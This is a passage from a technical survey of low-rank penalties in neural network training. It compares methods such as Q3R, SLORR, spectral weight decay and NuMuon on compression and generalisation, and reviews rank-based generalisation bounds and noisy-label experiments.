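whose gradient with respect to U is λUVᵀV. This takes only matrix multiplications. As a penalty on the product it is Schatten-2, so it does not favour low rank. With balanced factors, gradient flow on this penalty shrinks a singular value x at a rate of 2λx², compared with 2λx for weight decay on the factors. Frobenius decay therefore shrinks large singular values proportionally faster than small ones, which flattens the spectrum.

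In 2021, Khodak and colleagues tested Frobenius decay on WideResNet-28-10, an image classifier with 36.5 million weights. On CIFAR-10, versions with 6.7% as many weights had an error of 3.89% with Frobenius decay and 5.31% with weight decay on the factors, while the full network had an error of 3.21%. At 1.7% of the weights, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with errors of 7.23% for Frobenius decay and 7.62% for weight decay.

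They also factorised a ResNet-56 into full-size matrices and merged them after training, as LoRITa does with two factors. On CIFAR-10, the factorised network reached 92.95% accuracy with weight decay on the factors and 94.13% with Frobenius decay, compared with 93.15% for the ordinary network. So a nuclear norm penalty may make a network easier to truncate but less accurate before truncation. However, these networks use batch normalisation, so the difference may come from the effective learning rate instead.

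### Training the singular values themselves

Yang and colleagues write each layer's weight matrix as U diag(s) Vᵀ and train U, s and V as separate variables. If the columns of U and V stay perpendicular and of unit length, the absolute values of the entries of s are the singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm, so training doesn't require computing a singular value decomposition.

Ordinary training would not preserve that form, because moving scale from s to U lowers the penalty without changing the layer. Yang and colleagues therefore add

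(1/r²)(‖UᵀU − I‖² + ‖VᵀV − I‖²)

to the objective, where r is the number of columns. Without this term, a ResNet-56 lost about two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 even before any truncation.

A 2020 method penalises each layer's singular values during training, then discards the smallest ones, up to a chosen share of the layer's squared Frobenius norm, and trains the smaller network further without the penalty. The resulting ResNet-110 needed 6.42 times fewer operations and reached 93.47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.62% for the uncompressed network. The Hoyer measure worked better as the penalty when the aim was to lose little accuracy, while the nuclear norm worked better at extreme compression.

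Training the same small architecture from random weights gave 91.03%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a network should start at full rank. But the network trained from scratch had 164 epochs, while the compressed one had 164 before truncation and another 164 after it, so the extra training may explain some of the gap.

### Decomposing the full matrix only occasionally

Alvarez and Salzmann had already applied the nuclear norm to full weight matrices in 2017. According to Andriianov and colleagues, the 2017 method trains the network normally but periodically soft-thresholds the singular values of each matrix. Thresholding once every T steps has to subtract about Tηλ from each singular value to match a penalty of strength λ with learning rate η.

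Ghosh, Nguyen and Kümmerle (2025), in *Q3R*, worry that such sudden changes interfere with gradient training. Andriianov and colleagues found no sign of this in a language model with 124 million parameters, where thresholding once every 10 to 50 steps gave the same results as thresholding at every step.

Q3R (quadratic reweighted rank regulariser) also decomposes each matrix only occasionally, but it applies a smooth penalty at every step in between. It starts from a function that adds up, over the singular values σ,

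- σ²/2 if σ is below a cutoff ε;
- ε² log(σ/ε) + ε²/2 if σ is at or above it.

Ghosh and colleagues call this a smoothed log-determinant. Its slope at a singular value σ is σ below the cutoff and ε²/σ above it. Singular values below the cutoff therefore shrink as they would under weight decay, while those above it shrink less the larger they are.

Following the gradient of this function exactly would require a decomposition at every step. Q3R instead takes a snapshot W′ of the matrix, decomposes it once and keeps its singular vectors u′ᵢ and v′ⱼ. It then writes the current matrix W in those coordinates, with entries wᵢⱼ = u′ᵢᵀWv′ⱼ, and penalises

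½ Σ wᵢⱼ²/(cᵢcⱼ), where cᵢ = max(σ′ᵢ/ε, 1)

and σ′ᵢ is a singular value of W′. This is weight decay with a different strength for each entry. At W = W′, its gradient equals that of the smoothed log-determinant. Ghosh and colleagues believe that the quadratic, with a suitable constant added, never falls below the original function, but they don't prove it.

Every T steps, Q3R replaces the snapshot with the current weights and updates the cutoff ε. The user chooses a target rank r, and the new ε is the smaller of its current value and the (r+1)-th singular value. For example, suppose the singular values are 3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4 and the target rank is 2, so ε = 0.7. The table gives the gradient of the penalty for each singular value just after an update.

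| Singular value | Gradient | Gradient as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 5% |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 34% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 100% |

As the small singular values decay, ε decreases too, and the penalty shrinks the two large ones less. Like weight decay, the penalty never makes a singular value exactly zero, so the network still needs truncating at the end. Ghosh and colleagues apply the penalty's gradient outside Adam's rescaling, as AdamW does with weight decay.

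An experiment compared Q3R with LoRITa on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. The table gives the test accuracy after truncation for one setting of each method.

| Weights kept in the transformer blocks | 100% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rank penalty | 68.4% | 15.2% | 12.1% | 12.5% |
| LoRITa, three factors | 72.7% | 67.4% | 50.4% | 38.6% |
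| Q3R | 69.9% | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.4% |

Before truncation, LoRITa gave a more accurate network than Q3R. With 40% of the weights kept, the two were almost equally accurate, and with fewer kept, Q3R was much more accurate.

The benefit was much less clear on ImageNet, a larger image dataset. Before truncation, a ViT-Base trained with Q3R had an accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 51.8% for one trained with Adam. When truncation kept half the weights in each block, the accuracies were 45.6% and 45.2%, and when it kept a tenth, they were 1.4% and 1.9%. The Q3R network started ahead but lost more accuracy to truncation, although a rank penalty is meant to reduce that loss.

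### Approximating the polar factor

Matrix multiplications alone can approximate the polar factor. The classical method is the Newton–Schulz iteration. Divide W by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and repeat

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

Each step leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns each singular value x into 1.5x − 0.5x³. Repeating the step moves every nonzero singular value towards 1, which turns X into the polar factor. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

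Small singular values take longer, because each step multiplies them by only about 1.5. A value of 0.01 reaches only 0.076 after five steps. This affects most singular values of a large matrix, because dividing by the Frobenius norm makes them small. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the root mean square of the singular values is then about 0.03.

The optimiser Muon uses a degree-five polynomial that multiplies tiny singular values by about 3.4 per step. With its usual coefficients, 0.01 becomes 0.034, 0.118, 0.400, 1.09 and 0.70 over five steps. As the last step shows, the values end up scattered around 1 instead of converging to it, which is a drawback. A newer method, Polar Express, uses a different polynomial at each step.

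González-Martínez and Liu's SLORR uses Polar Express to approximate the polar factor P of a weight matrix W. The sum of the entrywise products of W and P then estimates the nuclear norm of W. SLORR penalises either this norm or the squared Hoyer ratio, and both gradients can be computed from P and W. It keeps the network's original matrices, needs no target rank and stores nothing between steps.

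Six steps of Polar Express take about 36n³ operations for an n by n matrix. This is more than a textbook decomposition takes, but all of the operations are in matrix multiplications. The number doesn't depend on the batch size, while training takes about 6n²B operations for the same matrix with B tokens per batch, so the penalty increases training computation by a fraction of 6n/B. For a width n of 4,096 and a batch of one million tokens, the increase is 2.5%.

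González-Martínez and Liu's error guarantee is very weak at the settings they use. For six steps with polynomials of degree five, and singular values as small as 0.001 after scaling, it bounds the spectral norm of the error in P by 0.9993, while replacing P with the zero matrix would give an error of 1. The evidence that the approximation is good enough therefore comes from the experiments, not the bound.

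They measured the overhead of three methods on the same vision transformers, relative to training without a penalty:

| Method | ViT-B/16 time | ViT-B/16 extra memory | ViT-L/16 time | ViT-L/16 extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRITa, two factors | 1.007× | 0.57 GB | 1.010× | 2.02 GB |
| SLORR | 1.037× | 0.34 GB | 1.055× | 1.21 GB |
| Q3R, updated every 5 steps | 1.656× | 1.14 GB | 3.059× | 4.05 GB |
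| Q3R, updated every 300 steps | 1.055× | 1.14 GB | 1.139× | 4.04 GB |

LoRITa was the fastest, using a more efficient implementation than the original. Q3R's computation becomes manageable when updates are infrequent, and infrequent updates still seemed to work well at this scale.

In language models, González-Martínez and Liu tested only the Hoyer version, using models with 135 million and 560 million parameters. It increased training time by less than 1% on average. The regularised models had slightly higher perplexity than ordinary models before compression, but lower perplexity after truncation removed 10% of the weights in the transformer blocks. The gap widened as truncation removed more weights.

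### Spectral weight decay

Spectral weight decay, from October 2026, applies the nuclear norm in the way that AdamW applies the squared Frobenius norm. Andriianov and colleagues first take an Adam step without any decay,

Z = W − ηΔ,

where η is the learning rate and Δ is Adam's update direction. They then subtract a multiple of the polar factor of Z:

W_new = Z − ηλ UVᵀ, where Z = USVᵀ.

The correction lowers every singular value above ηλ by ηλ, as soft thresholding does. Keeping it outside Adam matters because Adam would rescale each entry of the polar factor separately, which would change its singular vectors.

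The update differs from soft thresholding for singular values below ηλ. With ηλ = 0.0005, soft thresholding sets a value of 0.0002 to zero. The update with the exact polar factor changes it to −0.0003, that is, a singular value of 0.0003 with one singular vector reversed. If nothing else changes, the next step returns it to 0.0002, and it keeps alternating between the two.

In practice, the approximation of UVᵀ keeps very small singular values from crossing zero. Andriianov and colleagues compute UVᵀ with five Muon iterations, which together multiply a very small singular value by at most about 485. The approximate polar factor is therefore nearly proportional to such values. If Z has a Frobenius norm of 30, a very small singular value shrinks by about 0.0005 × 485/30 = 0.8% per step, so it decays gradually towards zero.

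They also compared this update with exact soft thresholding at every step in the 124-million-parameter model. The effective rank followed nearly the same path, but with exact thresholding the validation loss rose late in training and ended higher than with the approximate update. They don't explain why the approximate update, which needs less computation, did better in this test.

One can also compute the polar factor from W before the Adam step, as in SLORR's formula for applying the penalty outside the loss. The two choices differ most when a matrix is close to losing rank, since a tiny step can then reverse a singular vector. For a 1 by 1 matrix, the polar factor is the sign of the number, so a step from 0.001 to −0.001 changes it from 1 to −1. In language models, the order made little difference at small learning rates.

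### How much compression does it give?

Andriianov and colleagues trained Llama-style language models with 124, 257 and 500 million parameters on educational web text. In the 257-million-parameter model, increasing the penalty strength λ from 0 to 0.7 lowered the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. This comparison shows the effect of the penalty, but not whether it works better than ordinary weight decay.

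The compression tests include ordinary weight decay. They replace each matrix with two factors whose rank is the matrix's effective rank, rounded down to a multiple of 16 to suit the GPU. They do not compress the token embeddings or the output layer, because the penalty hardly lowers the rank of either and truncating them damages the model badly. The truncation method, SVD-LLM, uses statistics of each layer's inputs to limit the error in the layer's outputs as well as its weights.

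The table gives the best results for the 500-million-parameter model when its loss may rise to 4% above that of the best uncompressed model.

| Training | Compression | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weight decay | 1.14× | 1.01× |
| Spectral weight decay | 1.89× | 1.18× |

For a model with a loss of 3, the 4% increase in loss from this compression corresponds to about 13% higher perplexity. When the increase was near 2%, the speed-up was 1.09×.

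Factorising a layer improves speed much less than size. It replaces one large matrix multiplication with two small ones, so the GPU has to start an extra operation and store an intermediate result, which cancels part of the speedup. The factorised models were faster only with large batches, and the figures above are for a batch size of 256. A factorised model serving a single user would use less memory but probably wouldn't run faster.

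The result also depends on how the weights are truncated. On one 124-million-parameter model trained with λ = 1, keeping the largest singular values of each weight matrix gave 1.43× compression and raised the loss by 0.036. SVD-LLM gave almost the same compression and raised the loss by 0.020. SliceGPT, which removes whole rows and columns after rotating the weights, gave only 1.22× compression and raised the loss by 1.52. A model with a low effective rank is easy to compress with a method that exploits its rank, but not necessarily with other methods.

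### Why is fine-tuning not enough?

Andriianov and colleagues tested whether a short fine-tuning run could lower the rank of an existing model, which would avoid the expense of pretraining a new one. They fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter model, pretrained with ordinary weight decay, on 32.8 million tokens, or about 1.3% of the pretraining data. At the same effective rank, the loss was substantially higher than when they had used spectral weight decay throughout pretraining. One run lowered the effective rank by 15.9% and raised the loss by 2.46%, a far worse result than in the larger model, where the effective rank fell 2.17-fold and the loss rose by 1.10%.

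The update suggests a reason. Each step lowers a singular value by about ηλ, so the total reduction over a run is at most about λ times the sum of the learning rates. A short run needs a much larger λ to remove the same singular values, and the experiments used values from 4 to 250 instead of 0 to 7. Training then has only a few steps to move useful information out of the directions being removed. During pretraining, the network can avoid relying on those directions from the start.

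Longer training runs seem to work better. González-Martínez and Liu also found it hard to lower the rank of language models during fine-tuning without harming their general abilities. But they made pretrained image classifiers more compressible by training them for another 30 epochs on ImageNet, which takes about 37,500 steps at their usual batch size of 1,024.

### Limiting the update instead of the weights

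NuMuon, a variant of Muon from Dolatabadi and colleagues, applies the nuclear norm to the updates instead of the weights. Among all updates with spectral norm at most ρ, Muon uses the one that lowers the loss fastest according to its averaged gradient M. NuMuon also requires the update's nuclear norm to be at most τ.

The best update again has the singular vectors of M, with its sign reversed. If M has singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ ..., the singular values s₁, s₂, ... of the update should maximise

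σ₁s₁ + σ₂s₂ + ..., with every sᵢ at most ρ and their sum at most τ.

The solution allocates the budget τ to the largest σᵢ first. When τ = kρ, the update has k singular values equal to ρ and the rest equal to zero. In practice, Dolatabadi and colleagues choose k directly. In their main experiments, k starts at full rank and falls to a quarter of that during training, and a randomised algorithm finds the top k directions without a full decomposition.

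NuMuon constrains its updates, but it does not penalise the weights or limit their rank. Four updates whose rank is a quarter of the width can add up to a full-rank matrix, so the weights become more compressible only if successive updates keep using similar directions. Dolatabadi and colleagues found some evidence of this in one attention matrix, where the main directions of NuMuon's updates stayed closer to those of the weights than Muon's did.

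They trained a Llama-style model with 1.8 billion parameters using three optimisers. The table gives its perplexity on WikiText2, a standard test text, before and after 40% compression with two truncation methods.

| Optimiser | Uncompressed | SVD-LLM | Dobi-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 18.75 | 27.94 | 28.83 |
| Muon | 15.39 | 26.39 | 20.44 |
| NuMuon | 17.56 | 19.18 | 18.63 |

NuMuon's perplexity was 14% higher than Muon's before compression, and each training step took 18% longer. After compression, its perplexity was lower than Muon's, by 27% when the truncation method was SVD-LLM but only 9% when it was Dobi-SVD, which learns where to truncate each layer.

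A tighter limit on the rank of the update raises perplexity before compression but reduces the increase that compression causes. In a 0.6-billion-parameter model, fixing k at 5% of full rank gave a perplexity of 29.1, which rose to 31.9 after 80% compression. With Muon, perplexity rose from 19.2 to 50.3. Starting with a high rank and lowering it in stages to 25% gave 20.0 before compression and 33.4 after, which is much lower than the fixed 5% limit before compression and nearly as low after.

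When Andriianov and colleagues trained with Muon and applied spectral weight decay to the weights, the loss rose steeply as the rank fell. The optimisers Adam and Lion gave a better trade-off between loss and rank. The penalty strength needed for a given rank also depends on the optimiser. An average effective rank of about 300 required λ = 0.8 with Adam, 0.4 with Muon and 4 with Lion.

### Which methods can one compare?

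González-Martínez and Liu made the broadest direct comparison, with more than 150 runs on ImageNet. When they continued training pretrained networks, at least one version of SLORR usually came close to Q3R and sometimes beat it, while LoRITa was mostly weaker. LoRITa did better when they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, as its designers intended. They used only two factors for LoRITa, so they didn't test its stronger penalties. No method or version of SLORR was best in every comparison.

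Andriianov and colleagues compared spectral weight decay with two other methods, Cuttlefish and Prehab, on 124-million-parameter language models. Cuttlefish trains at full rank until the layers' stable ranks settle, then switches to thin factors. Spectral weight decay reached a substantially lower effective rank than Cuttlefish at a similar loss in all four matched settings. Prehab prepares a trained model for truncation by fine-tuning it with a smooth substitute for rank. Spectral weight decay also lowered the rank more than Prehab at a similar loss, although the loss still rose too much for practical use.

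The published results for SLORR and spectral weight decay are not directly comparable because one reports perplexity with a fixed share of the transformer-block weights remaining, and the other reports the greatest compression within a limit on the loss. Both used language models of about half a billion parameters and the same collection of educational web text. NuMuon's figures differ from both in model size, optimiser and test text.

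In these tests, the largest language model trained with a penalty on the weights had 560 million parameters, and the largest trained with a limit on the update had 1.8 billion. The spectral weight decay and SLORR models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train small models on much more data to improve their performance. When González-Martínez and Liu trained their 135-million-parameter model on four and eight times as much data, it became harder to compress, both with the penalty and without it. The regularised models kept an advantage, but models that train longer can probably be compressed less than those trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

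## Do low-rank penalties improve generalisation?

A network generalises well if it does nearly as well on new data as on its training data. The claim that low rank helps can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that low-rank networks have a smaller theoretical limit on the difference between training error and error on new data, that they have lower error on new data, or that low rank causes the lower error.

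### What a generalisation bound is

The generalisation gap is a network's expected loss on a new example minus its average loss on the N training examples. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on this gap that holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples. The trained network depends on these examples, so most bounds hold for every network in some set at once, an approach called uniform convergence.

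In the simplest case there are only K possible networks, and the loss is always between 0 and 1. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality says that the gap exceeds t with probability at most e^(−2Nt²). Adding up over all K networks shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

√((log K + log(1/δ))/(2N)).

If a network has P weights of 16 bits each, log K is about 11P, so the bound grows like √(P/N). A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 20 takes 40,000 numbers to describe instead of a million, which makes the bound about five times smaller.

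### A bound based on the Schatten-q penalty

Trained matrices are only approximately low-rank, so counting parameters this way would treat nearly all of them as full-rank. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* avoids this problem by splitting the singular values of an m by n matrix at a threshold τ. Let S be the matrix's Schatten-q penalty, and suppose the inputs have length at most 1.

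Each singular value above τ adds at least τ^q to S, so there are at most S/τ^q of them. Describing the part of the matrix with these singular values takes about (m + n)S/τ^q numbers. The remaining part has a squared Frobenius norm of at most τ² min(m, n). Older norm-based results show that describing its outputs to accuracy ε takes about τ² min(m, n)/ε² numbers, however many singular values it has. Raising τ lowers the first count and raises the second. When τ^(q+2) = Sε², the two counts are (S/ε^q)^(2/(q+2)) times m + n and min(m, n), respectively.

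The resulting bound on the gap, up to constants and logarithms, is √(T/N), where

T = (c^q S)^(2/(q+2)) × min(m, n)^(q/(q+2)) × (m + n)^(2/(q+2))

and c is the largest input length times the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the outputs. T is therefore a rough guide to how many training examples are needed.

T is the rank times m + n at q = 0, and is proportional to c times the Frobenius norm at q = 2. For q in between, T depends on both the rank and the size of the weights, so a decrease in one can offset an increase in the other. For a deep linear network with L layers, the theorem uses q = 2/L. The penalty S is then at most the average squared Frobenius norm of the layers, so a network with a small weight decay penalty also has a small bound.

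For example, take two 100 by 100 matrices with a Frobenius norm of 10. One has four singular values of 5 and the rest are zero, and the other has a hundred singular values of 1. The table gives T for both.

| q | Rank 4, c = 1 | Full rank, c = 1 | Rank 4, c = 100 | Full rank, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 20,000 | 800 | 20,000 |
| 2/3 | 1,060 | 5,320 | 10,600 | 53,200 |
| 1 | 1,170 | 3,420 | 25,200 | 73,700 |
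| 2 | 1,410 | 1,410 | 141,000 | 141,000 |

The more general form of the theorem lets one choose q after training. With c = 1, the best choices of q give 800 for the low-rank matrix and 1,410 for the full-rank one, so low rank lowers the bound on the gap by only a quarter. The norm is already small enough to give a good bound without low rank. With c = 100, the best values are 800 and 20,000, and the bound for the low-rank matrix is a fifth of that for the full-rank one.

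### Nonlinear networks

For ReLU networks, the proof approximates one layer at a time, closely enough that the later layers can't magnify the error beyond ε. Each layer then contributes a term like T, except that c is multiplied by the product of all the layers' spectral norms, and the layer's own penalty S is divided by σ₁^q. The ratio S/σ₁^q equals the rank at q = 0 and the stable rank at q = 2. Each layer can have its own q.

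If q = 0 in every layer, each layer contributes its rank times the sum of its input and output widths. For L layers of width w and rank r, the number of examples needed grows like L²wr, instead of L²w² if all the weights are counted. A refined version replaces the spectral norms of the earlier layers with the measured size of their activations, which is usually much smaller.

### Earlier bounds from Schatten norms

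Before this, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, had bounded the gap by a multiple of

(input length) × √L × (product of the layers' Frobenius norms)/√N.

Older proofs removed one layer at a time and multiplied the bound by 2 each time, which gave a factor of 2^L for a network with L layers. Golowich and colleagues also removed one layer at a time, but they did so inside an exponential and took the logarithm at the end, which reduced the factor to √L.

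Their bound does not depend on the width, but the product of norms can be very large. If every layer has r singular values equal to 1, the product is r^(L/2), so the number of examples needed grows like L × r^L. The table compares this with the newer bound for ten layers of width 1,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Rank of each layer | Golowich and colleagues | Rank-sparse bound, q = 0 |
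|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
| 4 | 10 million | 800,000 |
| 20 | 100 trillion | 4 million |

The older bound is better at rank 2 and useless at rank 20.

Golowich and colleagues also removed the dependence on depth, using an argument about rank. A matrix's Schatten norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, and for finite exponents the two are equal only at rank one. If the ratio of the Schatten norm to the spectral norm, multiplied across many layers, stays bounded, at least one layer must be close to rank one. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix barely changes the output, and the later layers then compute a function of a single number, which adds little complexity. The Frobenius version of this bound falls only like N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. It also requires the product of norms to stay bounded as depth grows, an assumption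 Golowich and colleagues call quite restrictive in practice. These results cover Schatten norms with exponents of at least 1, while the newer bound allows any q from 0 to 2.

They also proved that limiting only the spectral norms can't give a bound independent of width. The same is true of any Schatten norm with an exponent above 2.

### Are the bounds too loose to explain anything?

A generalisation bound should at least fall as the number of training examples, N, grows, since networks trained on more data generalise better. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that norm-based bounds, including that of Golowich and colleagues, can rise instead. This happens if fitting more data makes the product of norms grow faster than √N, even though the test error falls.

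Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that better norms would not be enough to explain generalisation. They construct problems in which gradient descent finds a classifier with low test error, yet every uniform convergence bound is close to its maximum, even when it covers only the classifiers gradient descent is likely to find.

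The complaint about norms applies less to the rank-sparse bound, because at q = 0 the norms appear only in logarithms. The bound therefore falls with more data unless the ranks also rise. But it is still a uniform convergence bound, so the deeper objection to such bounds applies.

The bound is also vacuous here. For the rank-4 matrix above and 50,000 examples, √(T/N) is 0.13, but the constants and logarithms in the full theorem multiply this by about 50,000, while the loss can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* acknowledges that its bounds are vacuous for large networks unless one optimises the bounds aggressively.

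The paper therefore tests how the bounds change with width, leaving out constants and logarithms. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the networks had extra linear layers and strong weight decay to encourage low rank. As the width rose from 300 to 700, accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed about the same, and the new bounds grew more slowly than the alternatives. On CIFAR-10, with q fixed at a moderate value, the new bounds and the test error were roughly constant between widths of 300 and 700, while a parameter-counting bound kept growing. Above 800, the new bounds began to rise again. The new bounds can therefore reflect unused capacity in a wide network, at least when training has encouraged low rank, but they don't predict its test error.

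### Training on wrong labels

A smaller generalisation gap doesn't guarantee a lower test error, because the penalty may raise the training loss by more than it reduces the gap. For example, a network whose weights are all zero has almost no gap but performs at chance.

The largest improvements in test accuracy come from experiments with wrong training labels. Andriianov and colleagues compared spectral weight decay, which applies a nuclear norm penalty outside the optimiser, with ordinary weight decay on the same matrices. They replaced 10%, 25%, 40% or 60% of the training labels at random, trained for a fixed number of epochs and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test data.

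For images, they trained a fully connected network and a recurrent network, each with about 15 million weights, on only 3,000 MNIST examples for 60 epochs. For text, they fine-tuned the language model BERT-base on four classification tasks for 25 epochs, penalising the change from the pretrained weights instead of the weights themselves. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over five random choices of wrong labels.

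| Task | Labels replaced | No decay | Ordinary decay | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 10% | 88.0% | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 40% | 65.3% | 67.1% | 75.0% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 60% | 45.7% | 45.8% | 63.6% |
| MNIST, recurrent | 60% | 51.7% | 51.2% | 65.6% |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 10% | 66.9% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 60% | 41.0% | 61.3% | 65.9% |
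| BERT, DBpedia | 60% | 73.7% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Spectral decay's largest gains over ordinary decay were 17.8 points on MNIST and 4.6 points with BERT, both with 60% of labels replaced. With BERT, spectral decay had a higher average than ordinary decay on every task at every noise level, but most of its improvement over no decay came from keeping the weights close to their pretrained values, which ordinary decay also does.

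This setting strongly favours any penalty that limits memorisation. The networks are large, the examples are few and there is no early stopping, so only the penalty and the training method limit memorisation. If the replacement labels are drawn evenly from all ten digits, then at 60% noise 46% of the labels are still right and each wrong digit accounts for only 6%. A network that learns what similar images have in common can therefore still find the right answer. A network that memorises every label will often repeat the wrong label of a similar training image, and should be right about 46% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy of the fully connected network without decay.

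In a single linear layer with whitened inputs, ordinary weight decay multiplies every output by the same factor, so the class with the highest score never changes. This may explain why it did so little on MNIST. A nuclear norm penalty removes small singular values, which random label errors tend to produce because the errors have no common pattern.

The size of the practical benefit is less certain. Andriianov and colleagues assumed that no clean validation data would be available for early stopping, but they used clean validation data to tune the penalty strengths. Anyone with such data could also use it to stop training early, and the experiments don't compare the penalties with early stopping. At 10% noise, the fully connected network had the same mean and standard deviation with spectral decay as with no decay, which suggests that tuning chose a penalty close to zero.

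### When lower rank makes predictions worse

Lowering the rank raised the validation loss of the 257-million-parameter language model from the compression experiments. The model was pretrained on about 5 billion tokens from a much larger collection, so it had little chance to memorise repeated examples.

Results on clean image data are mixed. LoRITa raised accuracy before truncation, but Khodak and colleagues' networks did better with Frobenius decay, which doesn't favour low rank. A penalty can also push the rank below that of the true function. Parkinson and colleagues give an example of a jagged, lower-rank function that fits the training data but would predict badly between the training points.

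### Is low rank the cause?

In grokking experiments, researchers can watch a penalty change a network's predictions after the network has fitted the training data. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, trained a small ReLU network to add modulo 97 on 40% of all pairs of numbers. With a small nuclear norm penalty, the network first memorised the training pairs and only much later got the other pairs right.

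They also prove how long the second phase takes. Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the penalty causes most of the change in the weights. Each step then moves the weights by an amount proportional to γλ, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength, so approaching the lowest-penalty fit takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(γλ). Halving λ should double that number. The theorem assumes a small penalty and a condition on the loss near the starting point. It describes when the penalty gets close to the lowest value possible for a network that fits the data, which improves test accuracy only if a fit with a low penalty also generalises.

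In the addition task, penalising the sum of absolute weights or the sum of squared weights produced delayed generalisation, as penalising the nuclear norm did. With the absolute-value penalty, the sum of squared weights grew while the network continued to generalise, so a decrease in that sum can't be the general explanation. All three penalties might still work by lowering the rank, but this comparison doesn't test that. Tan and colleagues, whose theory links grokking to a slow fall in rank, don't claim that low rank is the only mechanism.

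Low rank most clearly causes better generalisation when the data come from a low-rank matrix. It helps there because the matrix being learned really is low-rank. In shallow matrix factorisation, Notsawo and colleagues found that recovering the true matrix required a nuclear norm penalty. Weight decay alone changed the error suddenly but did not recover the matrix. Deeper factorisations could recover it with no explicit penalty, as in earlier experiments on implicit regularisation.

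Andriianov and colleagues suggest that lower effective rank limits a network's capacity to memorise noisy labels, but spectral decay also changes the size of the weights and the course of training. Truncating the network trained with ordinary decay to the effective rank of the one trained with spectral decay would test their explanation. If truncation alone recovered most of the 17.8 points, low rank would be the likely cause; otherwise, the benefit would more likely come from how the penalty affects training.
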